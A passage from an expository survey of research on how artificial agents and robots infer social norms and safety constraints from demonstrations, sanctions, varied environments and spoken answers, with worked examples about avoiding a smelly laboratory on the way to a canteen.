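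The shape of the graph may matter too. Cranefield and Dhiman mention that it was a tree, so only one direct route connects any two places. If the agents' plans were direct routes, a compliant journey could be evidence against a ban on the places it passed through, but not evidence for a ban elsewhere, because the agent had no other way to go. The experiment would then be a weak test of how well the method learns from the routes people avoid.

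### Searching a larger set of norms

The method has to list every possible norm in advance, which is impossible if norms can contain conditions of any length. Cranefield and Dhiman therefore describe the possible norms with a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions. Each rule has a probability, and these determine each norm's starting probability. "No norm" starts at 50 percent, and short, general norms start higher than long, specific ones.

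The learner searches possible norms using Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a random search that spends more time on more probable answers. It starts with a random norm, replaces a randomly chosen part, and compares the new version with the old one. The new version has a better chance of replacing the old one if it is more probable given the demonstrations. The learner repeats this thousands of times. Cranefield and Dhiman also made the search less likely to accept norms that explain the demonstrations no better than the assumption that there is no norm.

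In their test, a robot arm clears colored blocks from part of a table and puts each one down in one of three zones. Under the real norm, after the robot puts a red block in zone 1, it must put the next block in zone 2. The norm also includes an exception, a strong permission that always allows the robot to put square blocks in zone 3.

The permission affects behavior, so the learner can find evidence for it. After a red block goes into zone 1, a compliant robot has only one choice for a triangle but two for a square. If the robot sometimes puts squares in zone 3 at that point but hardly ever puts triangles there, an obligation with an exception fits the pattern better than an obligation alone. A permission that overrides nothing would not change what the robot does, so the learner would select the shorter expression without it, even if somebody explicitly granted the permission.

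In this test, nobody reacts when the robot ignores the norm. The learner sees some runs with violations and has to know in advance what share of all runs they make up. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 55 percent and ran three trials at each level. Up to about 25 percent, the most probable expression the search found was the real norm or an equivalent one. At higher levels, "no norm" was sometimes more probable than the real norm, so a better search wouldn't have solved the problem.

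If the learner instead adopted the norm that came up most often in the search, its precision was between 77 and 98 percent and its recall between 88 and 98 percent. However, separate runs of the search did not settle on the same distribution of norms, and a standard measure of their disagreement grew as the runs got longer, so how often a norm came up is not a reliable estimate of its probability. Cranefield and Dhiman also tested only one real norm on the robot task. On the earlier travel task, their method did about as well as the older one when 1 percent of agents ignored norms, with slightly better precision and worse recall. When 30 percent ignored them, it did somewhat worse on both measures.

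### How people interpret an objection

People also learn from violations and reactions, in a way that resembles the Bayesian calculation. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 participants in the United States two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who has been watching without Bailey's knowledge, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. The possible norm is an obligation to return trays. In the other story, Avery drops some paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up. The possible norm is a prohibition on littering.

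In both stories, participants considered the norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again if the onlooker objected. They also took the objection as evidence that the onlooker personally wanted the tray returned or the paper picked up.

Tan and Ong wanted to know how people think norms and wishes combine to produce behavior. They compared three causal models:

- **Fully connected:** A norm changes what people want and also influences their actions directly.
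- **Joint effect:** Norms and wishes both influence actions, but norms don't change what people want.
- **Desire mediation:** A norm influences actions only by changing what people want.

One simpler model left out norms, and another left out wishes. The researchers asked some participants for the probabilities each model needs, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm and Bailey didn't want to. They used these to calculate each model's predictions, then compared the predictions with what other participants concluded from the characters' actions. The table shows the correlations.

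| Model | Returning trays | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wishes only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

For littering, the fully connected model fits best. The desire mediation model overestimates how likely participants thought the norm was after Avery dropped the paper, because it attributes the littering mainly to Avery's desires.

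The results for trays are inconclusive. Participants said that people would be more likely to want to return their trays if there were a norm, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also said that a norm would make people more likely to return their trays whether or not they wanted to, which contradicts desire mediation. The fully connected model should therefore have done best, but it did worst of the three, and no better than the model without norms.

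Tan and Ong suggest that the averages did not single out one model because participants varied too much in how they thought about norms. They also suggest that prohibitions conflict with people's wishes more often than obligations do, which would make a norm's separate influence easier to see. But the experiment included only one norm of each kind, so the difference could also come from something particular to trays or litter.

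Both norms were familiar, and many participants were already sure of them before anyone in the story had acted. This made it hard to measure whether compliance increases belief in a norm. The study shows how people revise a belief about a norm they already know, which may differ from how they discover a norm in an unfamiliar place.

### Examples labeled good or bad

A learner can receive demonstrations that somebody has already labeled good or bad, instead of inferring violations from people's reactions. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) studies how to find a norm that every bad trace breaks and no good trace breaks. Each norm has a condition that activates it, a forbidden or required state, and a deadline.

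In their example, heavy trucks sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. The three good traces show trucks driving slowly on the street, a lighter vehicle driving fast there, and a truck driving fast somewhere else. In the two bad traces, a truck exceeds 15 miles per hour on the street. One norm that fits these traces forbids a truck from exceeding that speed from when it enters the street until it leaves.

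The good traces narrow down the norm as much as the bad ones do. Without the fast car, a ban on all speeding in the street would also fit, and without the truck speeding elsewhere, a ban on speeding trucks everywhere would fit too. But more than one wording can still fit the labels. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a ban on driving a truck fast in that street, with no condition or deadline, would also fit all five traces.

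For other sets of traces, no norm of this form fits. Suppose one walker waits at the entrance for a step before going to lunch, another sets off at once, and only the first walk is labeled bad. Both walks pass through the same situations in the same order, so the second also breaks any norm of this form that the first breaks. A rule against loitering would need a notation that can count steps.

Even when a suitable norm exists, finding it can take a long time. A label applies to a whole trace, so it doesn't show which step was at fault, whereas a rebuke usually comes soon after the offense. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding a norm that fits the labels is NP-complete for both obligations and prohibitions. Checking a proposed norm is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

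In this work, a "bad" label means that the system failed to achieve its objective, such as avoiding crashes. The learner therefore finds a norm that would separate success from failure in the data, whether or not drivers already know that norm. To learn a group's existing norms, the labels would have to show whether someone broke a norm, because a walker can slip in the corridor without doing anything forbidden.

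Sometimes a learner has a few demonstrations that somebody has approved and many that nobody has checked. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from positive and unlabeled data. Suppose an instructor approves 20 walks to the canteen, none of which crosses the laboratory, while unchecked camera footage shows that 20 percent of all walkers cross it. If crossing were permitted and the instructor had chosen the approved walks at random, about four of the 20 should have crossed, and the chance that none would is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 percent. Seeing no crossings among the approved walks is therefore about 87 times as likely if crossing is banned as if it is permitted.

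The footage shows how often people cross when they are willing and able to, which can't be learned from compliant data alone. It doesn't have to identify which crossings were violations. But the calculation depends on how the instructor chose the approved walks. If the instructor approved only walks seen from an office overlooking the courtyard, we couldn't infer a ban from the absence of crossings.

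### When reactions mislead

A learner first has to recognize a sanction, which can be difficult. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) gives the example of drivers, who honk to criticize one another but also to warn of danger. People can usually tell the difference from the context. If one driver honks to warn another about a falling branch, a learner that treats every honk as criticism might infer a norm against driving near falling branches.

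Even a genuine rebuke may reflect one person's dislike rather than a norm. The Bayesian method allows for this by assuming that 1 percent of steps are punished for reasons unrelated to norms, but it treats these punishments as random. A colleague who hates the smell of the laboratory might scold everyone who comes out of it and nobody else. At 70 percent compliance, three rebukes from this colleague would multiply the odds of a ban by about 25,000.

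The agents who punish littering in the simulated park also begin by acting on personal values. In one experiment, four of the 100 agents did this, and the others learned from them that littering was forbidden. Whether this counts as discovering a norm or spreading one depends on how many of the others already objected to litter. It would help to know who delivers a rebuke and whether others join in. Cranefield and colleagues propose considering how trustworthy the people involved are, so that a learner would give less weight to someone who often accuses trustworthy people.

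Silence can also mislead a learner, because groups don't enforce all their norms. If people complied with a ban 70 percent of the time and reacted to only one violation in ten, an unpunished crossing should multiply the odds of a ban by 0.27. A learner that still assumes nearly every violation draws a reaction would multiply them by 0.006. After two unpunished crossings, its odds would be about 2,000 times too low.

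Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents make a similar mistake when they delete a norm because they no longer see sanctions. In one simulation, the agents that punished eating or littering had all left an area by about step 463, and by step 560 the agents there no longer had either norm. The researchers note that sanctions can disappear because nobody is left to enforce a norm or because everyone has accepted it and complies. In the second case, an agent that deletes the norm may then break it.

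Whether an unenforced rule counts as a norm depends partly on the definition. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* defines an action as normative if conventional patterns of sanctioning in a community back it. Under this definition, a rule that nobody would ever enforce is not a norm, even if it is written down. But a single violation that draws no reaction doesn't show that the convention is absent, since the only witness may have been in a hurry.

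By the same definition, a community can have a norm against something harmless. If people consistently scold anyone who wears a hat in the canteen, a newcomer has good evidence of a norm but no evidence that hats do harm. A learner trained on good and bad outcomes would probably miss this norm, because meals go equally well with and without hats. It might instead learn that people who run in the canteen often spill soup, even if nobody there has ever objected to running.

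When violations are rare, a learner could commit some itself. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention that an agent could test a suspected norm by, for example, dropping litter to see what happens. Deliberate tests have a statistical advantage because, if the learner crosses the laboratory as a test, its choice of route is not evidence about the norms and only the reaction counts. With the parameters Cranefield's group used, a rebuke then multiplies the odds of a ban by 98 whatever the compliance rate, and silence multiplies them by 0.02.

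The disadvantage is that if there is a rule, every test breaks it. Where enforcement is weak, the learner would also have to test many times. If one violation in ten draws a rebuke, it takes 29 crossings to have a 95 percent chance of at least one. People may be more patient with a newcomer or a robot than with a colleague, so even 29 crossings without a rebuke might not show that others may cross. If the rule exists because someone in the laboratory is handling a toxic gas, the first crossing could cause the harm that the rule was meant to prevent.

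## Does watching people in different situations separate the possibilities?

Watching people in different situations can help a learner separate the possibilities even if no one breaks a rule. Explanations that fit ten walks to the canteen equally well can predict different behavior when the building, the people or the setting changes. The table shows what four explanations predict, assuming that only one is true and that the laboratory is a shortcut.

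| Why people avoid the laboratory | The other routes get longer | A shorter fourth route opens | A walker doesn't mind the smell | People visit a building where an equally smelly laboratory is open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids crossing it. | They stay out for longer. | They use it. | The walker stays out. | They cross the laboratory. |
| A rule requires the corridor or the courtyard. | They keep to those routes for longer. | They ignore it. | The walker stays out. | They cross the laboratory. |
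| They dislike the smell. | They cross once the detour is worse than the smell. | They use it. | The walker crosses. | They stay out. |
| The door is locked. | They never cross. | They use it. | The walker stays out. | They cross the laboratory. |

No single change separates all four explanations, but every pair differs in at least one column.

### Longer detours

In the earlier model, each step subtracts 1 point and crossing the laboratory takes two steps. Suppose people always choose the best route and the smell adds a penalty of 5. They stay out of the laboratory when the other routes take six steps and cross it when those routes take eight. A learner that sees both choices can conclude that the penalty is between 4 and 6.

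If people still stay out when the other routes take 12 steps, the learner knows only that the penalty is at least 10. Longer detours raise this lower bound, but no finite detour can show that people would never cross.

If a fire blocks the corridor and the courtyard, people will run through the laboratory even if a rule forbids it. The rule may have an exception for fires, or they may break it. Either way, the crossing shows that the door wasn't locked, but it doesn't distinguish a prohibition from a dislike, because people will also cross a room they dislike if the alternative is bad enough. Detours therefore measure how much people will give up to avoid the laboratory, but not why they avoid it.

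### A fourth route

If there are only three routes to the canteen, a ban on the laboratory allows the same walks as a requirement to use the corridor or the courtyard. A fourth route separates the two rules, because only the ban allows it.

Suppose a new footbridge reaches the canteen in three steps, which makes it worth 7 points, while the corridor and the courtyard are each worth 6. In Scobee and Sastry's model of choice, with β at 1, about 58 percent of walkers would use the footbridge if the only rule were a ban on the laboratory. If ten walkers in a row ignore it, this favors the requirement over the ban by a factor of about 5,300. A single compliant walker using it would rule out the requirement. The factor would be much too high if people hadn't noticed the footbridge or were still following old habits, so the learner should wait until they know about it.

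The same idea works for duties. Kasenberg and Scheutz found that their demonstrations fitted a duty to vacuum and a duty to have a clean room equally well. Giving the demonstrator a broom as well would help tell them apart, because a demonstrator with a duty to vacuum would not use the broom, while one that only had to get the room clean would use whichever tool was quicker.

### Different people and settings

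Tastes usually vary from person to person, so it matters whether the ten walks came from ten people or from one person on ten days. Suppose half of all people mind the smell enough to avoid the laboratory, and their tastes are independent. Without a rule, the chance that ten people would all avoid it is then about one in a thousand. One person avoiding it on ten days is much weaker evidence of a rule, because there is a one in two chance that this person would avoid it anyway.

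People with different goals are especially informative. A courier in a hurry gains more from the shortcut than someone out for a stroll, and a person heading to a storeroom may pass the laboratory without wanting lunch. If all of them go around the laboratory, a shared rule becomes more plausible.

However, people can share a reason to avoid something without a rule. If the laboratory leaks a toxic gas, everyone will stay out for their own sake. A rule can also make some people avoid something that others don't. If staff cross the laboratory and visitors don't, a norm may apply only to visitors. The learner should check whether the differences follow people's roles or their tastes.

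Changing the setting can test a particular explanation. If people start crossing the laboratory after it gets better ventilation, they probably stayed out because of the smell. If they cross it only at weekends, a rule may forbid crossing during working hours, although the laboratory may also smell less when nobody is working there.

A learner that has only seen weekdays will probably infer a ban that is too general, and it needs a way to correct this later. In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) describe a system that infers constraints in rounds. After each round, it changes its reward to penalize breaking the inferred constraints, and it can add exceptions to earlier ones. In the canteen example, a system like this could keep its ban on the laboratory and add an exception for weekends.

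### Norms among agents with their own interests

Oldenburg and Tan turn the idea of shared avoidance into an algorithm. They start from a Markov game, which is like an MDP but has several agents, each with its own reward. Their norm-augmented Markov game adds a set of possible norms, each agent's starting belief about which of these norms the others follow, and a penalty for breaking norms the agent believes in.

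A newcomer learns by looking for behavior that seems to go against an agent's own interests:

1. It works out how valuable each action would be to another agent, with and without a particular norm.
2. It converts these values into probabilities, much as Scobee and Sastry's model does.
3. It watches what the agent does and raises or lowers its belief in the norm accordingly.
4. It does this for every possible norm and every agent it can see. The agents are assumed to share the same norms, so evidence from one also counts for the others.

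Suppose an agent gains 1 point more by taking an apple from a neighbor's territory than by leaving it. Without a norm, the agent would leave the apple about 27 percent of the time. In the experiments, an agent loses 1 point for breaking a norm, so a norm against taking the apple would make both choices equally good, and the agent would leave it 50 percent of the time. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.9. The learner initially gives each norm a 5 percent probability and adopts it at 95 percent. In this simplified case, it reaches that threshold after seeing ten apples left alone. Each apple taken multiplies the odds by about 0.7, so one violation doesn't rule out the norm.

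To simplify further, the newcomer assumes that everyone else already knows the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes about them.

In the main experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", for 300 steps. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms, up to five of which were in force. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times. In the table, precision is the share of adopted norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that the newcomer adopted. Cranefield and colleagues counted permitted journeys instead of norms.

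| Norms in force | Precision / recall after 75 steps | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% / 9% | 8% / 40% | 6% / 57% |
| 3 | 24% / 37% | 21% / 63% | 18% / 83% |
| 5 | 47% / 25% | 43% / 57% | 32% / 83% |

The newcomer found most of the real norms in 300 steps, which Oldenburg and Tan contrast with the millions needed by methods that learn norms without a model of the environment. But the newcomer started with a list of possible norms that included the real ones, and it could see everything the others did.

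It also adopted many false norms. With five norms in force, the averages imply it ended up with about 13, about nine of them false. More observation made this worse, and precision fell in every row.

One reason is that some situations never arose. The newcomer came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted, but the agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became that dirty. The newcomer could have refuted this false norm only by seeing agents move when pollution was above that level, so watching 300 more steps beside a clean river wouldn't have helped.

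Another reason is that the newcomer assessed each norm as if it were the only one. A duty to clean the river when it is more than 30 percent polluted leads to behavior that also fits a duty to clean it at 35 or 40 percent. A learner that compared whole sets of norms could infer that the first duty makes the others unnecessary, but the newcomer adopted several of these duties.

The newcomer also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer often concluded that the duty didn't exist. After 300 steps, its average belief in the duty was only about 40 percent.

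The experiment does not show whether the method can distinguish a norm from a shared taste. Every agent got the same reward for eating an apple, and the agents differed in role, territory and position. If all the agents secretly disliked apples from one orchard, the newcomer could easily infer a ban on eating them.

### Norms that spread among learners

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan tested whether norms last when the population changes. Six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans. When one died, a new agent that didn't know the norms replaced it. The norm against eating too many apples lasted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a new agent could learn it from all five of the others.

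The agents eventually forgot their obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Only one other agent had the same role as the newcomer, so the newcomer had less behavior to learn from. Every ten steps, the agents also chose at random which of the norms they partly believed in to follow, and they often dropped an obligation before fulfilling it. This gave the next generation even less evidence.

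In a third experiment, three agents started without any norms to learn. They sometimes followed a norm they suspected might exist, and the others took this as evidence for it. The group converged on shared norms, many of which were useless. One was a ban on moving while facing east, which emerged in about six of the 13 runs. (The paper gives the figure as 0.46 percent, but with 13 runs it must mean a share of 0.46.)

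Such norms persist because the agents lose points for breaking anything they believe is a norm, whether or not it benefits the group. They also show why agreement between people can be misleading. If ten people avoid the laboratory because they have seen one another avoid it, their behavior is not ten independent pieces of evidence that somebody banned it. But if each now thinks the others expect them to stay out, avoiding the laboratory may have become a real norm, even though it began as a mistake.

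### Constraints shared across tasks

People often obey the same constraints while doing different things. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen, where nobody should break a plate whether they are making toast or washing up. They give their learner the reward for each task, and it searches for one constraint that explains all the demonstrations.

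Like other methods of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, this method alternates between planning under the current constraint and penalizing whatever its plans do more often than the demonstrators did. With only one task, this training pushes it toward forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. More tasks make that harder, because behavior missing from one task may appear in another. For example, someone walking home may pass through a place that nobody visits on the way to lunch.

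To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues require enough tasks to provide as many different demonstrators' policies as there are combinations of a state and an action. They need this many because the constraint assigns an unknown cost to each combination, and each policy provides one equation about these costs. A grid with 100 cells and four actions would need 400 policies. Every demonstrator must also behave optimally and be right at the constraint's limit, so that they could earn more reward without it. No policy may be a mixture of the others.

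Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding for realistic problems. They show that a learner that has seen enough tasks drawn at random from some range will do well on average on new tasks from the same range. The number of tasks required grows only slowly with the number of possible constraints, but halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. The learner may still be wrong about places that these tasks rarely involve.

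One test of the method used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted against it. In each of ten tasks, the robot had to reach a different cell on the right-hand side. A learner trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate learners and combining their answers also failed. A single learner trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real maze.

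An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), learns more cautiously from varied tasks. It also assumes that the learner knows what each demonstrator is trying to minimize. The learner generates ways to do each task that would reduce that quantity further. If the demonstrator would have chosen any of these had it been safe, each must break the constraint somewhere. The learner combines them with the safe demonstrations to work out which areas must be unsafe. The method recovers only part of the constraint, but guarantees that this part is correct if its assumptions hold.

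### When the learner doesn't know the rewards

Both methods depend on knowing what people want, which is often the hard part. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume only that the demonstrations are safe. They consider constraints that limit an average over someone's behavior, such as the earlier rule that allows coffee on at most three-quarters of days.

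Suppose one person drinks coffee on 20 percent of days and another on 70 percent, and both obey the rule. Someone who copies each of them half the time will drink it on 45 percent of days, which must also be allowed. In general, any mixture of safe policies is safe. The learner therefore treats all mixtures of the demonstrations as safe and chooses only from them when it gets a new task.

Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe. For any behavior outside the guaranteed-safe set, some combination of rewards and constraints would make all the demonstrations optimal and that behavior unsafe. If everyone takes the corridor or the courtyard, the learner can safely alternate between them. But it can't be sure that crossing the laboratory is allowed, however different the walkers' unknown goals were, or conclude that crossing is forbidden, since perhaps nobody wanted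 to cross it.

The method is therefore safe even without varied demonstrations, but it needs them to be useful. To guarantee that the learner will eventually find the best safe policy, Lindner and colleagues assume that demonstrators' rewards come from the same range as those of future tasks, and that demonstrators pursue these rewards at least approximately. Under these assumptions, the demonstrations will over time include every extreme of permitted behavior that a future task could require. With ten constraints and ten relevant features of behavior, there would typically be on the order of 100,000 such extremes.

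In one test, a simulated car learned from demonstrations of left and right turns at an intersection and then had to drive straight on. It obeyed the speed limit and the other constraints. Methods that learned rewards usually avoided crashes but often drove too fast or too close to other cars. The cautious method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and when it couldn't find a policy in its safe set, it left the car stationary before the intersection.

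Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of earlier behavior can't generalize meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. The driving test partly answers this, since going straight was new to the car. But the objection applies fully to the laboratory, because if no demonstrator ever crosses it, the learner will always take the long way around, even if everybody is free to cross.

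The two groups also disagree about whether a single penalty can represent a shared constraint. Lindner and colleagues prove that sometimes no shared penalty can explain the behavior in two tasks, even if the learner knows both rewards. The coffee rule, for example, was equivalent to a larger penalty for people who liked coffee more. Kim and colleagues reply that their method avoids this problem because it learns one constraint but weights it differently in each task.

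Some newer work, such as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, still uses a single task, so it lacks the evidence that people with other goals would provide.

### When the learner chooses the situation

So far, the learner has had to wait for useful variation, but a learner that can choose the situations could test exactly what it needs to learn. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person whose total reward has two parts: a known part that belongs to the current task, and an unknown part that stays the same in every task and covers things like health, money and respect for moral and legal principles.

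If the learner can choose any task, it can find the unknown part by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the learner believes the penalty for crossing the laboratory is between 0 and 100 points, and it can offer people a bonus for crossing. It starts with a bonus that gives them a net gain of 50 points before the penalty. If the person refuses, the penalty is at least 50, and the next offer is 75. If the person accepts, the penalty is at most 50, and the next offer is 25. Seven offers narrow the range to less than 1 point. Amin and colleagues show that a learner can do this for every state at once, so the number of tasks doesn't grow with the size of the building.

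A person who treats the ban as absolute would refuse all seven offers, and the learner would estimate the penalty at between 99 and 100. The method works because Amin and colleagues assume that the unknown reward has a known limit, which excludes absolute bans. Even when the estimate is correct, it combines all the person's lasting motives, including dislikes and rules.

If the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues guarantee a limit on how many significant mistakes it makes, but no longer guarantee that it will find the reward. The person watches the learner and demonstrates the right behavior when it makes such a mistake. The limit holds even if someone chooses the tasks to be as unhelpful as possible. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner finds out little about the person's reward but can copy the first demonstration.

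Changing the environment is often more practical than changing what people earn. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention moving objects or adding obstacles. Their learner works in rounds:

1. It collects a range of rewards that would explain the demonstrations so far.
2. For each available environment, it finds the policy that does best on average across these rewards, and calculates how much worse this is than knowing the true reward.
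3. It chooses the environment with the largest expected loss, because its current knowledge would be least adequate there.
4. It watches an expert in that environment and updates the range of rewards.

In the canteen example, the learner might close the courtyard and lengthen the corridor. A walker who only dislikes the smell and one who obeys a ban might then take different routes.

In one test, a learner watched an expert walk through mazes with three possible goals and patches of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. Random mazes didn't reveal all the goals either, and some had no solution. When the learner chose three mazes itself, it found all three goals and at least most of the lava.

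Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested the idea on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, giving each learner 50 demonstrations. The table shows how well agents trained with the learned rewards did in new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | One environment | Randomly chosen environments | Environments chosen by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
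| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Half-Cheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and probably with the Swimmer. For the other two robots, random environments did about as well as chosen ones. Both did considerably better than a single environment, so varying the environment can help even when the variations are random.

These learners infer rewards, so they would represent a forbidden patch of lava and a disliked one by the same negative number. They also look only for differences that would affect how well they do in one of the available environments. If a ban and a dislike lead to the same best route in every layout the learner can arrange, it would stop testing. It would then be unprepared for a fire, or any other situation outside those layouts where the difference matters.

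## What can a learner find out by asking?

A learner that sees ten walks that all go around the laboratory can't tell from them whether a rule keeps people out. If it can talk to one of the walkers, it could ask, "May I cross the laboratory?" No trace contains the answer, because a trace records only what happened, not what the rules allow.

If the rules don't conflict, crossing is obligatory, optional or forbidden, and two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which:

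| "May I cross the laboratory?" | "Must I cross it?" | Status of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No | No need to ask | Forbidden |
| Yes | Yes | Obligatory |
| Yes | No | Optional |

The order of the questions affects how many the learner needs. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that crossing is forbidden, 30 percent that it is optional and 10 percent that it is obligatory. Starting with "May I?" takes 1.4 questions on average, while starting with "Must I?" takes 1.9. Demonstrations can also make the second question unnecessary. If compliant people could have crossed and didn't, crossing isn't obligatory, so "May I?" is enough.

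One answer can provide as much evidence as many demonstrations. Suppose a learner asks a colleague whether crossing the laboratory is allowed, and the colleague answers correctly 95 percent of the time. A "no" multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If only 5 percent of people would cross the laboratory without a ban, it takes about 57 walks that avoid it to raise the odds as much. A "yes" divides the odds by 19, whereas walks that avoid the laboratory can only raise them.

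The answer a learner gets depends on how the question is worded. "Would it be wrong to cross?" usually gets the opposite answer to "May I cross?", but a colleague might call crossing wrong because it would disturb an experiment, even if no rule forbids it. "May I cross?" is also about the person asking, so a technician and a visitor could get different answers. A "no" might only mean that the door is locked, which the learner can check by asking, "Would I be allowed to cross if it were open?"

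Who answers also matters. If the head of the laboratory says, "Yes, go ahead," this creates a strong permission, whereas another walker who says "yes" is only reporting what they think the rules are.

### A robot that asks questions

Pepper, the robot in *What am I allowed to do here?*, learned norms this way. Researchers drove it to ten places on a university campus: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. In each place it went through the same steps:

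1. Pepper turned its head to record a video, then guessed what kind of place it was in or reported that the kind was new.
2. An experimenter confirmed or corrected the guess by typing the right label.
3. Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular action was permissible there. It picked the actions at random from six, such as talking loudly and walking.
4. It stored each answer as a norm for that kind of place, with an interval that expresses its uncertainty.

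Pepper correctly identified four of the five places that belonged to a kind it had already seen, and correctly reported four of the other five as new. Three questions took about ten seconds. The researchers chose the limit of three arbitrarily, because they expected people to find a long list of questions annoying.

Pepper treated a single answer as certain and widened the interval only when it got a conflicting answer in another place of the same kind. Its final table has 24 entries, six of which reflect conflicting answers. Since Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, it must have asked about those six twice and the other 18, which it recorded as certain, only once. So every time it asked the same question in two places of the same kind, it got different answers.

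The experimenter gave all the answers, based on earlier research on norms, so the disagreements didn't come from asking different people. The study therefore shows that a robot can collect and store answers, but not that the people who use those libraries and kitchens would agree with them. Pepper also didn't use the norms to choose what to do, which the researchers left to future work.

### "Must", "should", "can" and "may"

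People don't always reply with a plain yes or no, so a learner also has to interpret their words. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a system that learns norms from English sentences. It maps the words to three statuses:

| Wording | Status |
|---|---|
| "Ought to", "should", "must", or a plain command such as "Sit in church" | Obligatory |
| "Can", "may" | Optional |
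| "Should not", "must not", "cannot", "do not" | Impermissible |

"Can" can mean ability or permission. "You can reach the canteen through the laboratory" could mean that a door connects the two rooms or that people are allowed to go that way. "Must" is similarly ambiguous, since "You must cross the laboratory to reach the storeroom" may state a rule or only describe the layout of the building.

"Can" and "may" are ambiguous even when they clearly refer to permission. Someone who asks, "Can I eat here?" wants to know whether eating is forbidden, so "yes" would be correct even if eating were obligatory. But someone who gives the instruction "You can eat on the bus" usually means that eating is optional. Olson and Forbus explain this by the expectation that speakers will be as specific as they can. If eating were obligatory, the speaker would have used a stronger word.

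The system treats each sentence as good but imperfect evidence. It assigns 0.9 of the weight to the status expressed and leaves 0.1 unassigned. Suppose a bus driver says, "You may eat on the bus," and a friend says, "You should not eat on the bus." The system multiplies the weights as follows:

- **Optional:** 0.9 from the driver × 0.1 unassigned from the friend = 0.09
- **Impermissible:** 0.1 unassigned from the driver × 0.9 from the friend = 0.09
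- **Still unassigned:** 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

The remaining 0.81 represents a contradiction, so the system discards it and scales the rest to sum to 1. "Optional" and "impermissible" each get about 0.47, with about 0.05 unassigned.

In Olson and Forbus's full example, another friend also says not to eat on the bus, a stranger says one should, and a sign says one can. The system then puts both "optional" and "impermissible" between 0.47 and 0.48. The interval is now very narrow although the disagreement is as strong as before, so a narrow interval doesn't mean people agree. The system also gives the driver and the sign no more weight than the stranger, although it stores information about each source that a later version could use.

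Unlike Pepper, the system separately records how common a behavior is, so it can learn both "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" without treating the second as evidence against the first.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that expressed a norm or said how common something was, and 135 that did neither. Some of the 135 were deliberately misleading, such as "Karli yelled in the library." The system recognized all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others, for a precision of 96 percent. It then correctly answered all 47 questions about what is obligatory, optional or forbidden, and all 47 about how common behaviors are. But these questions covered only what it had just learned, in one of two fixed wordings. Olson and Forbus had also written or simplified the training sentences themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would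 handle ordinary conversation.

A different system, described in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), turns instructions into temporal-logic formulas. "You must" adds a duty, "you mustn't" adds a ban, "you may" deletes a ban, and "you don't have to" deletes a duty. In one example, a user tells a shopping robot that it must not leave the store, then that it may. The robot's rules are then the same as at the start, with no record of the permission. Olson and Forbus's system would have kept both instructions as conflicting evidence, with "optional" and "impermissible" tied, as they were for eating on the bus after the driver and the first friend had spoken.

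The two systems also interpret "can not" in opposite ways. In Kasenberg and colleagues' system, "you can't" adds a ban, but "you can not" deletes a duty because it means you are free not to do something. Olson and Forbus list "cannot" as a sign of a ban. In speech, stress may be the only way to tell whether "you can not cross the laboratory" forbids crossing or permits staying out.

### Choosing which questions to ask

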